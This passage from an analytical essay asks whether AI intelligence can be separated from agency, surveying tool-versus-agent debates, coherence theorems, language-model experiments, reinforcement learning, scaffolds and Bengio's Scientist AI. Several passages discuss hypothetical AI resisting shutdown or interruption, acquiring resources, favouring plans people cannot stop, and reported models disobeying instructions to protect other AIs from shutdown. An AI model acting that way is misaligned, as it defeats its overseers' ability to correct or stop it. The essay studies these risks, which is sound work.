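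Bostrom's own objection, in *Superintelligence* (2014), is that the search for a solution could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody planned. A programmer defines success and leaves the software to find a solution. Since the software cannot check every possibility, it has to plan its search, deciding which to examine first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It might find that the surest way to succeed begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt. Bostrom thought that if this could happen, it would be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could see which criteria determined its output.

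Karnofsky's two-step scheme has a gap. Replacing "execute" with "display" gives people control over the final plan, but the machine still carries out its plan for searching without human approval. How much that matters depends on what it can do while it searches. A route planner chooses which roads to examine next, but it can only read from a map and write to its own memory, so it can't acquire more hardware. A system that can write and run programs on a machine with an internet connection has far more options. Bostrom's scenario requires a search that benefits from extra resources and can obtain them.

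One reader of *Tools versus agents* described a system that pursues a goal concerning only symbols. It receives a set of axioms and a mathematical statement, can write and run programs on a simulated computer, and scores itself on how quickly it finds a proof or disproof. After each problem, its operators restore it to its original state. The system plans, experiments and may even improve its own code, but it has no information about the people who built it. Another reader replied that it would become much more useful, and potentially dangerous, once its operators gave it knowledge of physics and human beings. Solving a hard problem may well require a powerful search for something that meets a standard, but the standard need not be about the state of the world.

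Neural networks make such limits harder to verify, because nobody writes their search procedures by hand. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons in more detail. He had expected that programmers could see how an AI reached its conclusions, but deep learning seemed to make this extremely hard. He also thought that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw potential in the tool approach, but thought it more likely to be infeasible than he had before.

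### When the best plan is to build an agent

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong imagines a user asking a tool AI for the best plan that the available resources allow. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. The tool might propose this indirectly, through a complicated plan that has this result as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult it constantly and always follow its advice.

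A reader objected that a tool instructed to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan could still be "build an agent". He is right, but his argument doesn't justify the word "want" in his title. A surgeon can truthfully tell a patient that an operation is the best option without wanting to operate. If the tool only ranks plans accurately, its users learn that an agent would be effective, and they can decline to build one.

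Armstrong made a more troubling argument in the earlier post. Suppose a plan begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would notice after the second murder and stop the plan, so it would fail and score badly. The plans that score well are those that people will not want to stop, or cannot stop once they have begun. This happens even if the tool does not optimise the wording of its report, because realistically predicting what a plan will achieve requires predicting how people will react as it unfolds.

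A reader of Grace's notes proposed having the tool assume that the people carrying out a plan will do exactly as it says. The tool would then not favour plans that are hard to stop, because it would never consider that anyone might try to stop them. The reader added that nobody should ask such a tool what a tool AI could do to reach a goal, because that question would bring back Armstrong's first problem. Under this assumption, some plans will fail because real people get tired or change their minds. Armstrong's arguments therefore show that safe planning tools need careful design, which may make them less useful, but not that every planner is an agent.

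### Are agents also more intelligent?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen makes the bolder claim that agents will be better than tools even at understanding and prediction, which are what tools are for. The essay also makes an economic argument about the cost of keeping people involved.

The essay offers what it calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can match any tool by choosing only to communicate, and it can do better where other actions help. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it looks far enough ahead for exploring to bring a net benefit.

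The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers have to choose between systems they can train. Adding options can improve the best one available, but it can also make the search longer. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to implement and can need much more computation to train, and he describes reinforcement learning as a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. He expects the advantage of agents to emerge as computers, data sets and problems grow.

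Most of his evidence concerns useful choices that a learning system can make. Within a single computation, it can concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, which machine-learning researchers call attention, or spend longer on difficult cases. During training, it can choose which examples to study and how much to adjust itself after each. Another system can choose the learning system's architecture. The learning system can also request new data or perform experiments. For example, if a glue fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, finding that temperature by testing every degree in turn could take 1,000 tests, while starting at 500 and halving the remaining range each time takes ten.

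Choosing when to stop collecting data also helps. Suppose a hospital has two treatments. One works for 75 percent of patients and the other for 25 percent, but nobody knows which is which. The doctors give them to patients in turn. A success counts as a vote for the treatment given, and a failure counts as a vote for the other, so each vote favours the better treatment with probability 3/4. If the doctors fix the number of patients in advance and go with the majority of the votes, they need 17 patients to be right 98.8 percent of the time. If they instead stop as soon as one treatment is four votes ahead, the probability of choosing correctly is

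$$\frac{1}{1+(1/3)^4} = \frac{81}{82} \approx 98.8\%$$

and they need an average of only 7.8 patients. The adaptive rule is as reliable with less than half the data, because it does not waste patients on a comparison that is already lopsided.

This supports Gwern's claim that choosing what to observe makes learning more efficient. But the stopping rule fits in a few lines of code, uses only the current score, and includes no preference about being turned off. Attention is an even clearer case, because a model can learn where to direct its attention purely from being scored on its predictions. Gwern's essay counts all of these choices as "actions" and so as evidence for agency. Using "agency" this broadly makes it easier to show that intelligence needs agency, but weakens the connection with the kind of agency that worries people, because none of these choices requires long-range plans or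 preferences about the wider world.

The case is stronger where a system has to act to find informative data. A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements contains few or no successes to learn from. An agent can make its best attempt, see what went wrong and improve. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional level to superhuman by playing against itself. Self-play also exposes a program to bad strategies that people avoid. A program trained only on human games may be unable to counter these strategies because they don't appear in its data.

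Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested what a system can learn without acting during training. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), they trained networks to imitate an expert that first experimented on a set of variables to find out which affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. The networks did no experiments of their own until they were tested, when they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. In a more complex environment, natural-language explanations helped networks generalise, even when two possible causes had always occurred together in training. A language model trained only to predict text could also learn an experimental strategy from a few examples with explanations in its prompt.

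The result weakens the claim that a system must act to learn how to investigate, but it has limits. Somebody had carried out the interventions in the training data, and the networks needed to intervene at test time to apply what they had learned. Later work on language models found that the skill does not appear reliably by itself. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave three models the simple task of finding the best of several options by trying them. Only GPT-4 explored adequately, and only when it was prompted to reason step by step and given a summary of its past results. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, then trained language models on records of a near-optimal exploration algorithm, and smaller models trained this way did better than larger ones without the training. These models are now old, but the improvement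 came from demonstrations, as Lampinen and colleagues' result would suggest.

Some hard problems will still require new experiments, but people can perform these on a tool's recommendation, as Karnofsky suggested. The hospital could follow the stopping rule with a doctor approving every treatment. Waiting for approval would hardly slow a trial that takes months, but it would be impractical for a program that learns from millions of simulated games.

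### Persistence on long tasks

Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that success on long tasks and behaviour that looks like wanting are nearly the same thing. Nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong in a large engineering project, so it succeeds only if those in charge notice each obstacle, find a way past it and return to the same target. A system that does this reliably acts as though it wants the outcome. Soares does not claim that such a system feels desire or resembles a human inside. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start talking about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

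The ability to recover from setbacks greatly raises the chance of finishing a long task. If a task has 500 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of a setback, a system that cannot recover from any of them has a 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 percent, chance of finishing. If the system can recover from 95 percent of setbacks, the chance of failing at each step falls to 0.05 percent and the chance of finishing rises to about 78 percent. Any training that rewards finishing will therefore strongly favour the ability to recover.

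Soares adds that a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it for. In the same way, natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but humans invented birth control. A system that is very good at overcoming obstacles but has acquired the wrong target might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Critics reply that the persistence may come from the scaffold or the task instead of the model. One critic expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds that prompt a model to plan, act, criticise the result and repeat. The model then only has to answer each prompt sensibly, while ordinary software keeps returning it to the goal. The task itself can also keep a model on its goal. When code fails a test, for example, the error message shows what remains to be done, so even a system with no memory of its purpose can take the next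 useful step.

This objection weakens Soares's argument as it applies to models, but not to whole systems. A model and a scaffold that together finish a year-long project still steer toward an outcome and could cause harm along the way, even if people can remove a goal more easily from a scaffold than from a model's weights.

It also matters which obstacles a system tries to overcome. A chess program steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent does, but it does not try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because its calculations cover only the board. A system that manages a large real-world project must take much more into account, and may well be able to predict that being switched off would prevent it from finishing. Whether it then resists depends on whether it treats its operators' decisions as limits on its task or as problems to solve. Soares has good reason to think that long tasks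 select for persistence, but he has not shown that this persistence would include resisting the people in charge.

The two sides have struggled to settle the question with predictions. When a critic asked Soares for some, a defender replied that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a system is "tool-like", and that learning how would take substantial scientific progress.

### What coherence theorems prove

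Another argument is that goals follow from consistency alone. Suppose a traveller prefers Lisbon to Madrid, Madrid to Naples, and Naples to Lisbon, and will pay £10 to exchange a ticket for one she prefers. She starts with a ticket to Lisbon. A dealer swaps it for Naples, then Naples for Madrid, then Madrid for Lisbon. She now has the ticket she started with and £30 less, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

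Coherence theorems say what preferences must be like to meet certain standards of consistency. In the best-known one, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed that an agent can compare any two gambles, that its preferences never run in a circle, that small enough changes in probability don't reverse them, and that mixing the same third gamble into two others does not change which it prefers. They proved that such an agent acts as if it assigned a number *u*, its utility, to every outcome and preferred whichever gamble had the higher average:

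$$A \succeq B \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> are the possible outcomes, and *p*<sub>i</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> are their probabilities under gambles *A* and *B*. Some writers on AI safety infer that training or self-improvement will remove wasteful inconsistencies and push capable systems toward maximising a utility function.

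Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018) that any behaviour fits some utility function, the problem Ngo illustrated with a stone lying still. If utility can depend on the whole history of what a system does, one can assign 1 to its actual history and 0 to every other. The traveller also counts as a perfect maximiser if she values making three exchanges and then going to Lisbon.

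The money pump is persuasive only because people assume that the traveller cares about where she ends up and how much money she has left. The theorem rules out a lot of behaviour under that assumption, but almost none without it. It therefore cannot show that an intelligent system will have preferences about the world, because it has to assume them. A reader of *Superintelligence 16* argued that we should worry about adaptive planning toward a goal, which a nuclear bomb lacks even if one can describe it as having a goal. Calling everything a maximiser hides this difference.

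Even a system that does care about outcomes may not need a complete utility function, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). Suppose somebody has no preference between a holiday and piano lessons, and still has none when the holiday comes with an extra £10. He might trade the holiday with £10 for the lessons, then trade the lessons for the holiday alone, leaving him £10 worse off. But he can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one he has already given up. This rule lets him keep his incomplete preferences without becoming exploitable.

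### Agents need world models, but do world models need agents?

*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more recent theorem, that anybody who can observe what a competent agent would do for each goal can work out an approximate model of its environment. The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully, where it can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. The goals may take many steps to achieve. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to a certain length *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. The model gets more accurate as the goals get longer and δ gets smaller. The guaranteed limit on its error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so making the goals four times as long cuts the limit by about half.

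The method offers the agent choices that reveal what it expects. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. A tester tells an agent to aim either for at most six openings in ten presses or for at least seven, and to commit to one with its first move. A competent agent chooses at least seven, which has a 65 percent chance. The tester then changes the options to at most seven or at least eight. The agent now chooses at most seven, which has a 62 percent chance. Where it switches shows that it treats the door as opening about 70 percent of the time. By repeating this for every action and state, the tester can reconstruct the environment's rules from the agent's choices alone.

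The theorem shows that broad competence at reaching goals requires knowledge of how the world works. An agent that is good only at goals it can reach in a single step need not have this knowledge, because it may know which action is best without knowing what the others would do. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from an agent that can pursue any goal it receives. This rules out one way of separating intelligence from agency, a highly general agent with no understanding of its environment, but it does not show that a system with a world model must be an agent. A simulator that predicts exactly how often the door will open has no preference about whether it does. Turning it into an agent requires adding a goal, a way of choosing actions and a means of carrying them out, which, as Tallinn pointed out, may take only a short program.

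## What do language models show about separating the two?

Language models offer the best available test of whether intelligence and agency can be separated, because developers build them in stages and researchers can examine what each stage adds. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then train it to be an assistant, often then a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, and finally make it part of an agent. If broad understanding always came with goals, the model should have goals after the first stage, when training has rewarded only accurate prediction.

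### The pretrained model as a simulator

People write for a purpose, so a model that predicts their text has to learn something about purposes. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article listed some of its author's beliefs but did not identify the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and had it write new ones, about a third of which matched each kind of author. A simple statistical test on the network's internal state, partway through an article, identified the kind of author with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first kind, 89 percent of the output matched that kind's beliefs.

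The same thing happens with real text. Andreas describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units came to track whether the reviewer liked the product and predicted good and bad ratings with 92 percent accuracy. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

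These findings fit what writers on AI safety call the simulator view. On this view, a pretrained model resembles the laws of a simulated world, and the people in its text are products of those laws. The model can therefore write characters who have goals without sharing those goals. For example, it can write a scheming minister's letters and then the scene in which his scheme fails, because many stories go that way. Pretraining does not reward it for favouring the minister. Its predictions during training never affect which text comes next, so it cannot improve its score by steering events.

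One objection is that a model trained on text written by people with goals acquires those goals. This is partly right, because a model that can portray a blackmailer convincingly can also plan blackmail, and a user can obtain the plan with a suitable prompt. But the encyclopedia network learned the beliefs of every kind of author without settling on any of them. Training on such text gives a model the ability to act out many goals, which differs from pursuing one goal in every context. The system can still harm people while it is portraying the blackmailer, although a new prompt can end the portrayal.

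Pretraining text sometimes supplies a particular goal. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, which the model completed with "making paperclips", a standard example of a runaway machine's goal. They find it extremely implausible that the model's later training encouraged this. The more likely source is the many stories about such machines in its pretraining text.

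A model that predicts text isn't necessarily limited to the intelligence of the people who wrote it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a list in which each entry shows the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts it has to find the factors, which is far harder. The essay acknowledges that no GPT will manage this for large primes. Prediction can therefore require superhuman ability, but training won't necessarily produce it.

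### Barak's intelligence forklift

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak uses pretrained models to argue for treating intelligence and agency separately. He compares intelligence to physical strength. With a forklift, he would be stronger than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk. The strength belongs to the driver and machine together, while the driver supplies the purpose. A pretrained model can likewise add intelligence to whoever uses it, whether a person or another AI. Barak sees no obvious limit to this, because almost any problem can be written as a text for the model to continue. For example, a model might read a year's physics papers and predict the next one.

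Barak accepts that developers can turn a predictor into an agent and that agents are useful. In the comments under his essay, he estimates that the predictor accounts for 99.9 percent of the computing resources behind an agent built on GPT-4, with fine-tuning, RL and prompts adding a thin layer. He expects models to keep learning mostly by prediction because stored data is convenient to learn from. A model can't be trained for trillions of steps if it has to act and wait for a reward at each one. He infers that many agents with competing aims, all using similar predictors, are more likely than a single dominant agent. He thinks this would be different from the usual scenario, but not necessarily safer.

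One commenter replied that intelligence and agency are logically independent but closely linked in practice. Training a network on varied, difficult tasks tends to produce both. The commenter also expected unlimited training on prediction to produce agency eventually, especially if the data included the actions of the model's own earlier versions. This last claim is speculative, but Marks and colleagues note that pretraining text now includes information about earlier AI systems, which appears to influence how current assistants behave.

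Barak's figure of 99.9 percent measures the share of computing power spent on pretraining, which is an imperfect guide to what controls a system's behaviour. A short period of later training can decide how a system uses everything it has learned. The figure also dates from 2023, and Marks and colleagues say that post-training, the stages after pretraining, grew substantially during 2025. Barak has a good case that prediction alone can produce broad understanding with little or no agency, but it is less clear that the two stay separate as post-training grows.

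### From predictor to assistant

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think that a model learns to portray a huge number of people and machines during pretraining, and that post-training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines its traits. If an assistant pursues a goal, the goal might then belong to this character and not to the model as a whole.

Marks and colleagues consider several other possibilities. At one extreme, the model itself has alien goals and the Assistant is only a mask. At the other, the model is neutral, like an operating system, and only the characters it runs have goals. An intermediate possibility is that the model has learned a simple rule for switching characters. If developers reward it for keeping users in conversation, it might switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system would then promote engagement even though none of its characters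 had that aim.

Two of their tests help narrow this down. In the first, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model wrote the rest of a programmer's notebook file in which such a request might appear, rather than a poem. A plain predictor might do the same, so this result is evidence against the model being an alien agent that pursues its goals in every context.

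In the second test, a user describes tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means a harmless probability problem, and tails means writing a program to work out how best to poison a city's water. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and the sides swapped, the model favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer. Its pretrained base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50 percent.

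This experiment directly compares a model before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model gave a fair coin roughly even odds. Afterwards it did not, even in text that was supposed to come from the user. The result supports Bengio and colleagues' argument that the later stages of training introduce preferences that pretraining does not reward. It falls well short of showing that the model has a plan to influence the world. The model may simply have learned to avoid text about harmful tasks, which could explain the bias.

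### What reinforcement learning adds to reasoning

Reasoning models are usually trained further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this removes the need for human ratings, and that useful habits of reasoning can emerge without anyone programming them.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. During training, the model's average score for a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. This looks like a large gain in intelligence, but the model may instead have become more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce occasionally.

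Researchers distinguish these possibilities by allowing many attempts. The score called pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain problem 2 percent of the time. It will usually fail on one attempt, but its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 99.4\%$$

RL could raise its success rate on the first attempt to 90 percent without making it able to solve anything new.

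Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that much of the gain is of this kind. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes their finding that standard RL often improves a model's first attempt but does not expand the set of problems it can solve in many attempts, and sometimes shrinks that set. The same paper explains that training may get stuck because a model earns no reward when every attempt at a problem fails, so it learns nothing from the problems that most require a new approach. The paper claims that a curriculum, which controls the order in which a model sees problems, can improve the model further.

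*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) investigated which changes produce the gain. It compared a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with an RL-trained version on 120 problems from the 2022 to 2025 AIMEs. On a single attempt, the pretrained model solved 10.0 percent and the RL version 19.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues then had the pretrained model write the solutions, but used the RL version's choice wherever the two models preferred a different next word or word fragment. This happened at only about 4 percent of positions, yet it raised the score to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain.

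The RL version consistently began with "Alright", and forcing the pretrained model to do the same recovered 35 percent of the gain. Later choices added further gains. Zhang and colleagues also inserted words such as "Wait", which RL-trained models often write before checking their work, but using fixed rules to decide where to put them did not reproduce the benefit. RL had improved the choice of what to write at particular points in an argument.

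Only four percent of the words were borrowed, but each one affects everything the pretrained model writes afterwards. The mixed solutions were nearly twice as long as the pretrained model's own, and almost as long as the RL version's. The mixture also kept more variety than the RL version. Over 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the RL version. This suggests that RL made the usual solutions more reliable but some others harder to reach.

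Other results show that later training can teach new skills. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Donoway and colleagues in which small pretrained models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. RL has also taught networks to play Go at a superhuman level from random starting weights, so they had no earlier ability to draw out. By contrast, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the limits of pretrained models as "largely unbreached". How far RL adds new skills rather than drawing out existing ones probably depends on how much of it developers use and whether the model solves the training problems often enough to learn from them.

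If RL mostly draws out existing ability, then most of a reasoning model's intelligence was already in the predictor, as Barak argued. But even this kind of RL matters a great deal for agency, because an agent that sends an email or deletes a file usually gets one attempt, while somebody with a reliable answer checker can sample 256 solutions and keep the right one.

### How software turns answers into actions

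A simple example shows how a scaffold makes an agent out of a model that only answers questions. Suppose a user wants the total of last month's three invoices, which are in a folder on her computer. The model has no means of opening the folder, but a short program can supply one:

1. The program sends the model the goal and a list of permitted commands, and asks which command should come next.
2. The model answers that the program should list the files. The program does so and adds the three file names to the text.
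3. The program asks again. The model picks the first file, the program reads it, and the text now includes an invoice for £120. Another round adds one for £80.
4. The model picks the third file, but this is a scanned picture and the program gets an error. It adds the error message to the text and asks for the next command.
5. The model answers with a command that converts pictures to text. The program runs it and finds an invoice for £50.
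6. The model answers that the total is £250. The program shows this to the user and stops.

The model only output the next step, but the system as a whole pursued a goal and found a way around an obstacle. Requiring the user to approve each command would bring the system much closer to Karnofsky's tool.

Results on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show how much this software can affect a model's score. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to act to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of OpenAI's newest model in September 2026 on two harnesses, or scaffolds for running such tests. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, where it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between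 requests and condenses long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on this harness.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and its oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to keep working out each game afresh. Retaining the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

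These settings gave the models no knowledge of the games but let them keep what they had worked out, so the low scores partly reflected memory loss. The model also matters greatly. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, uses scores from two different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, Astra's 62.7 percent is still about eight times Sol's score.

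A model can look like a weak agent because of the software around it, which somebody else can replace. A developer might keep a system less agentic by denying it memory between steps, but this would work only while the developer controlled the software. The benchmark is also narrow. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

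### Training on actions and their results

In RL on checkable answers, an episode usually ends when the model gives its answer, and nothing it writes changes the problem. With RL in an environment, each action affects what the model sees next, and the reward may depend on the result of a long sequence of actions. This training directly selects for models that choose actions by their consequences.

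Reinforcement learning may also extend what a model can do. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. The hardest questions required two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, the model first has to find out who the director is. Repeating a single search does not help with such questions, so the researchers varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each.

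With 64 attempts at each question and up to five searches per attempt, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once, and the RL version solved 81. A version that learned by imitating expert solutions to the same training questions solved 73. On maths problems, which the training did not include, the original and RL versions both solved 84 of 100.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded the model's abilities, but the evidence is weak. The RL version solved five questions that the original never did and failed one that the original had solved. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. There is stronger evidence that learning from the results of its own actions helped the model more than copying an expert's. The RL version solved nine questions that the version trained by imitation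 did not, while the reverse happened once. On the same assumption, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2 percent of the time. Zhai and colleagues add that RL made the model favour strategies it already had, and mainly improved how it used the information it found.

Five searches is also a very short task compared with those companies now give agents. On longer tasks, training has more opportunity to reward the persistence that Soares thinks will look like wanting. Marks and colleagues expect a massive increase in post-training to create more room for goals that do not belong to any character from pretraining. A comment on *The persona selection model* describes another possibility, that more RL distorts the existing character instead of replacing it. In either case, evidence that a pretrained model has no goals would be only weak evidence that it still has none after long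 training as an agent.

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon estimated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent results by up to 20 percent. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, but METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks mostly involve software and have clear measures of success, and a 50 percent chance of success is too low for many real jobs. The time horizon also describes a model together with its scaffold, so it shows that the combination can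 carry out long tasks, but not whether the model's weights contain a goal.

### Measuring goal-directedness

To find out whether a system has goals, one can ask how well a supposed goal predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). For a single choice among *n* options, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{p_\beta(a \mid s)}{1/n}\right], \qquad p_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid s,\,a]}$$

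Here π is the system's actual behaviour, *s* is the situation and *a* is the option it chooses. The utility function *U* represents the supposed goal. The prediction *p*<sub>β</sub> gives more probability to options that serve the goal better, and β controls how strongly it favours them. "Maximum entropy" means the prediction assumes nothing else about the system. The formula finds the value of β that best fits the behaviour, then measures how much better the resulting prediction is than a random guess.

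Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that always turns toward the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that turns toward it nine times out of ten scores 0.9 log<sub>2</sub>(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log<sub>2</sub>(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53. A mouse that always turns left also finds the cheese half the time, but scores 0 because assuming it wants cheese does not help predict its turns. The stone that posed a problem for utility theory scores 0 for every goal because it has only one option.

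However, the mouse that always turns left gets a full score if the supposed goal is to be on the left. The result therefore depends on which goals the observer tests, and a system with a goal that nobody thought of could score low on all of them. A low score can also come from a lack of ability, since a mouse that wants cheese very much may still score 0 for it if it cannot smell.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) addressed this second problem by measuring how fully models use their abilities. They gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks that required them to gather information, apply mental effort and carry out a plan. They also tested the necessary skills separately to estimate how well each model would do on the full task if it used those skills fully.

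For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks of unknown height. Choosing blocks at random gives an average of 60 centimetres. Separate tests show that the model measures and stacks well enough to average 90, but its towers average only 75. It achieves half the improvement over random choice that its abilities allow. If a clumsier model could average only 70 and does so, it is less capable but fully goal-directed on this measure.

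Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from task performance. Prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference. Intelligence and goal-directedness can therefore be separated to some extent in trained models, even when nobody designed the models that way. But the experimenters supplied the goals in these tests, so the results cannot rule out that a model has another goal of its own. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and developers have good reason to train such shortfalls away, because customers want a model to do each task as well as it can.

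## Can a highly capable AI be designed without goals of its own?

Pretraining gives a model broad understanding with little or no goal-directedness, but nobody designed it to avoid goals, and later training tends to add preferences. Some researchers have therefore tried to design a system that would stay free of goals however capable it became. The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, from Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), LawZero had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million in funding.

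### Theories and answers

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide Scientist AI into two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty. Suppose a drug did well in a small trial. The world model might give an 80 percent chance to the theory that the drug works and 20 percent to the theory that the result was a fluke. If a larger trial would succeed 90 percent of the time for a drug that works and 10 percent of the time for one that doesn't, the inference machine should put the chance of success at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent, rather than the 90 percent it would get by using only the more probable theory.

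Such numbers can also help scientists choose experiments. An experiment is most informative when competing theories predict different results, and scientists can calculate which experiments meet that condition. Bengio and colleagues therefore think scientists could get good experimental designs without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. They also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks the proposed actions of other AI agents, and later to help build superintelligent AI more safely.

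The paper proposes several measures to keep agency from emerging. The training objective does not depend on anything the system does in the world. It also has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to the correct probabilities. Operators can also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no effect on anything else. The paper argues for these measures without equations.

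### Recording who said what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplied the mathematics. The paper first traces implicit agency to two features of ordinary training. A model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning on human approval rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them.

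Bengio told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he worries about both. He mentioned experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a way of earning reward, but it is very human behaviour. His explanation is plausible, though on the simulator view the model may only be portraying a character who protects its own kind.

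To avoid imitation, Bengio and colleagues would convert nearly every sentence the network receives into a record that a particular source said it. For example, instead of the false statement that Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the network would receive the true record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in its online FAQ in 2025. "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, would become the fact that somebody said hello. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would go in as plain facts.

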